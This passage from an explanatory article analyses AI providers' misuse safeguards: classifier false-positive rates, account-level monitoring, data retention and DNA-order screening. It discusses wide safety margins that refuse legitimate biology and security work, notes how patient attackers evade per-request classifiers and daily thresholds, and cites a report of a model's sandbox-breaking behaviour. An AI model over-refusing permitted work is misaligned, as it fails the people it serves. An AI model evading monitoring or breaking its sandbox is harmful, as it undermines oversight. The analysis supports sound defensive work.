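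All the results for the two-stage system concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's safeguards also cover hacking and distillation, and they trigger more often. They trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions, but this figure can't be compared directly with 0.05 per cent because each session may contain many requests. If each request had a 0.25 per cent chance of triggering the safeguards, a session of 20 requests would have about a 5 per cent chance.

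### A hundred million requests a day

Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its only classifier, like the filter in the earlier invented example, catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Each day it would flag 950 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be right.

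The service then adds a stronger classifier that checks only the flagged requests. It confirms 95 per cent of the harmful ones and dismisses 99 per cent of the harmless ones. About 900 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the flags are right. However, the service now misses about 100 harmful requests a day instead of 50.

It could catch about 40 of these by making the first stage more sensitive. The last row shows the results if the first stage passed on 5.5 per cent of all traffic, including 99 per cent of the harmful requests.

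| Design | Harmful requests stopped, of 1,000 | Harmless requests stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Strict first stage, then a stronger one | About 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| Sensitive first stage, then a stronger one | About 940 | About 55,000 | 1.7% |

Anthropic's system resembles the last row. Its second stage flagged for refusal about one in 110 of the exchanges it received. At 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 50,000 refusals. If only 1,000 of those requests were harmful, at least 98 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes. Nobody outside the company knows the real share of harmful requests, but this example shows that a very low refusal rate doesn't mean most refusals are justified.

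The example also assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may wrongly flag a virology teacher's question. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. But the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

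People can't review this many flags. At five minutes per flag, the single classifier would need about 1,400 reviewers working six hours a day, and the strict two-stage design would need about 26. A provider can have people review the most serious cases, but it has to rely on automated decisions for the rest and keep the consequences of mistakes small, for example by giving the user an answer from a weaker model.

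### When one request reveals no intent

A user might ask Osprey to explain a published flaw in a brand of server, then to write a program that checks whether a given server has it. The user could be an administrator preparing to repair 300 machines or a criminal choosing a victim. A better classifier can't tell them apart, because the difference is whether the server's owner has given permission, and the request doesn't contain that information. Asking the user doesn't solve this, because a criminal can also claim to have permission.

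Legitimate biology research can also involve toxins and harmful microbes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the microbe they want to protect people against. Someone planning a weapon can describe their work as research of this kind.

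Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by also blocking requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin for hacking much larger than in any earlier launch, and at first it blocked almost all biology questions. In June 2026, during the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier to block a technique Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

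The company has since narrowed the margin:

- In August, a rewritten biology classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own testing.
- In September, Fable 5.1 reduced hacking-related interventions by about 60 per cent per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.
- In November, Fable 5.2 cut hacking-related blocks by another 60 per cent and biology-related ones by 40 per cent in early testing, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

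If the successive cuts applied to the same traffic, hacking-related blocks would have fallen by 84 per cent since Fable 5 and biology-related blocks by 91 per cent. Anthropic does not give the original block rates, though, so outsiders can't calculate how many harmless requests the safeguards still stop.

Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked, but it still isn't allowed to write programs that exploit them. Administrators looking for flaws benefit from this change, but it isn't evidence that the classifier has become better at recognising administrators.

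In a technical document on Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. The Ohio consultancy may have a client's written permission to break into the client's network, which makes the work harmless. But Fable's classifier is intended to block break-in tests, so stopping the consultancy would not count as a false positive. The classifier could therefore have a low false-positive rate and still refuse most of an honest security tester's work.

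### Keeping thirty days of requests

A provider can identify attackers more reliably by counting flags per account than by judging each request alone. Suppose the 100 million daily requests in the earlier example come from 2 million accounts that send 50 each, and 20 of those accounts send all the harmful ones. If the provider uses the single classifier and looks for accounts with at least three flags in a day, it should find all 20 attackers and about 40 innocent users. About a third of the accounts it finds would then be attackers, whereas fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests are harmful.

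This assumes that false alarms fall evenly on innocent users, which they don't. If 1,000 of the accounts belonged to security testers whose normal work triggered the classifier all day, the 20 attackers would be hidden among more than 1,000 innocent suspects. Trusted-access programmes help because the provider already knows who many of the testers are.

Keeping data for longer also reveals attackers who spread out their requests. Someone who sent two harmful requests a day would never get three flags in one day, but would get about 57 over 30 days, compared with one or two for an ordinary account.

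In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day minimum data retention period for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also applies it to their successors, on every cloud platform that offers them. Individual subscribers saw no change because the company already kept their conversations, but the rule affected businesses with zero data retention agreements.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that become visible only across many requests. Stored traffic can also reveal that a customer's login details were stolen, since the account starts to behave differently, and Anthropic's staff can learn from the real false alarms in it.

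Storage is cheap. At 10 kilobytes per exchange, 30 days of the invented service's traffic would fill about 30 terabytes. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because a bank or law firm might send a model documents that only certain people may legally see. A firm that lets another company hold its data may also have to notify its clients and change its contracts. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reports that Microsoft told employees its lawyers were evaluating the new requirements immediately after Fable 5's release. It also reports that Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years.

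By default, no Anthropic staff can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when the software flags it, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Many regulated companies still objected, so Anthropic designed a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic's software still scans the records for patterns, but sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

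The arrangement should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen login, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the warning. The classifiers that run during each answer still apply, but a patient attacker has already learned to avoid triggering them. So it matters which businesses Anthropic lets into the scheme, and the largest American banks are safer candidates than a company that registered last month.

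As of late November, Anthropic was also letting some eligible customers use Fable with no retention until the new system was ready for them. Anthropic still checks each of these customers' requests on arrival, but without the benefits of stored records.

### How DNA orders compare

Companies that make DNA to order also screen requests for dangerous uses, and they have much more time. Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms, and a specialist reviews close matches. Because making and shipping the DNA usually takes days or longer, the company can hold an order for an hour while the specialist reviews it, or for a few days while it contacts the customer, before deciding whether to ship it.

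False alarms are common because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, but DNA companies receive few enough orders for staff to review them. Suppose a DNA company receives 2,000 orders a day, its software wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, and a specialist needs half an hour to review each flag. That makes 50 hours of work a day, or about eight people working six hours each. The invented AI service had a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent, but it would need more than 8,000 people if its reviewers also took half an hour per flag.

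An AI provider could check a small number of requests at the same pace as the DNA companies. A vetted firm that asks Osprey for a working attack on a power grid's control system has probably planned the test weeks ahead, so it could wait an hour while someone at the developer reads the request and checks it against the contract.
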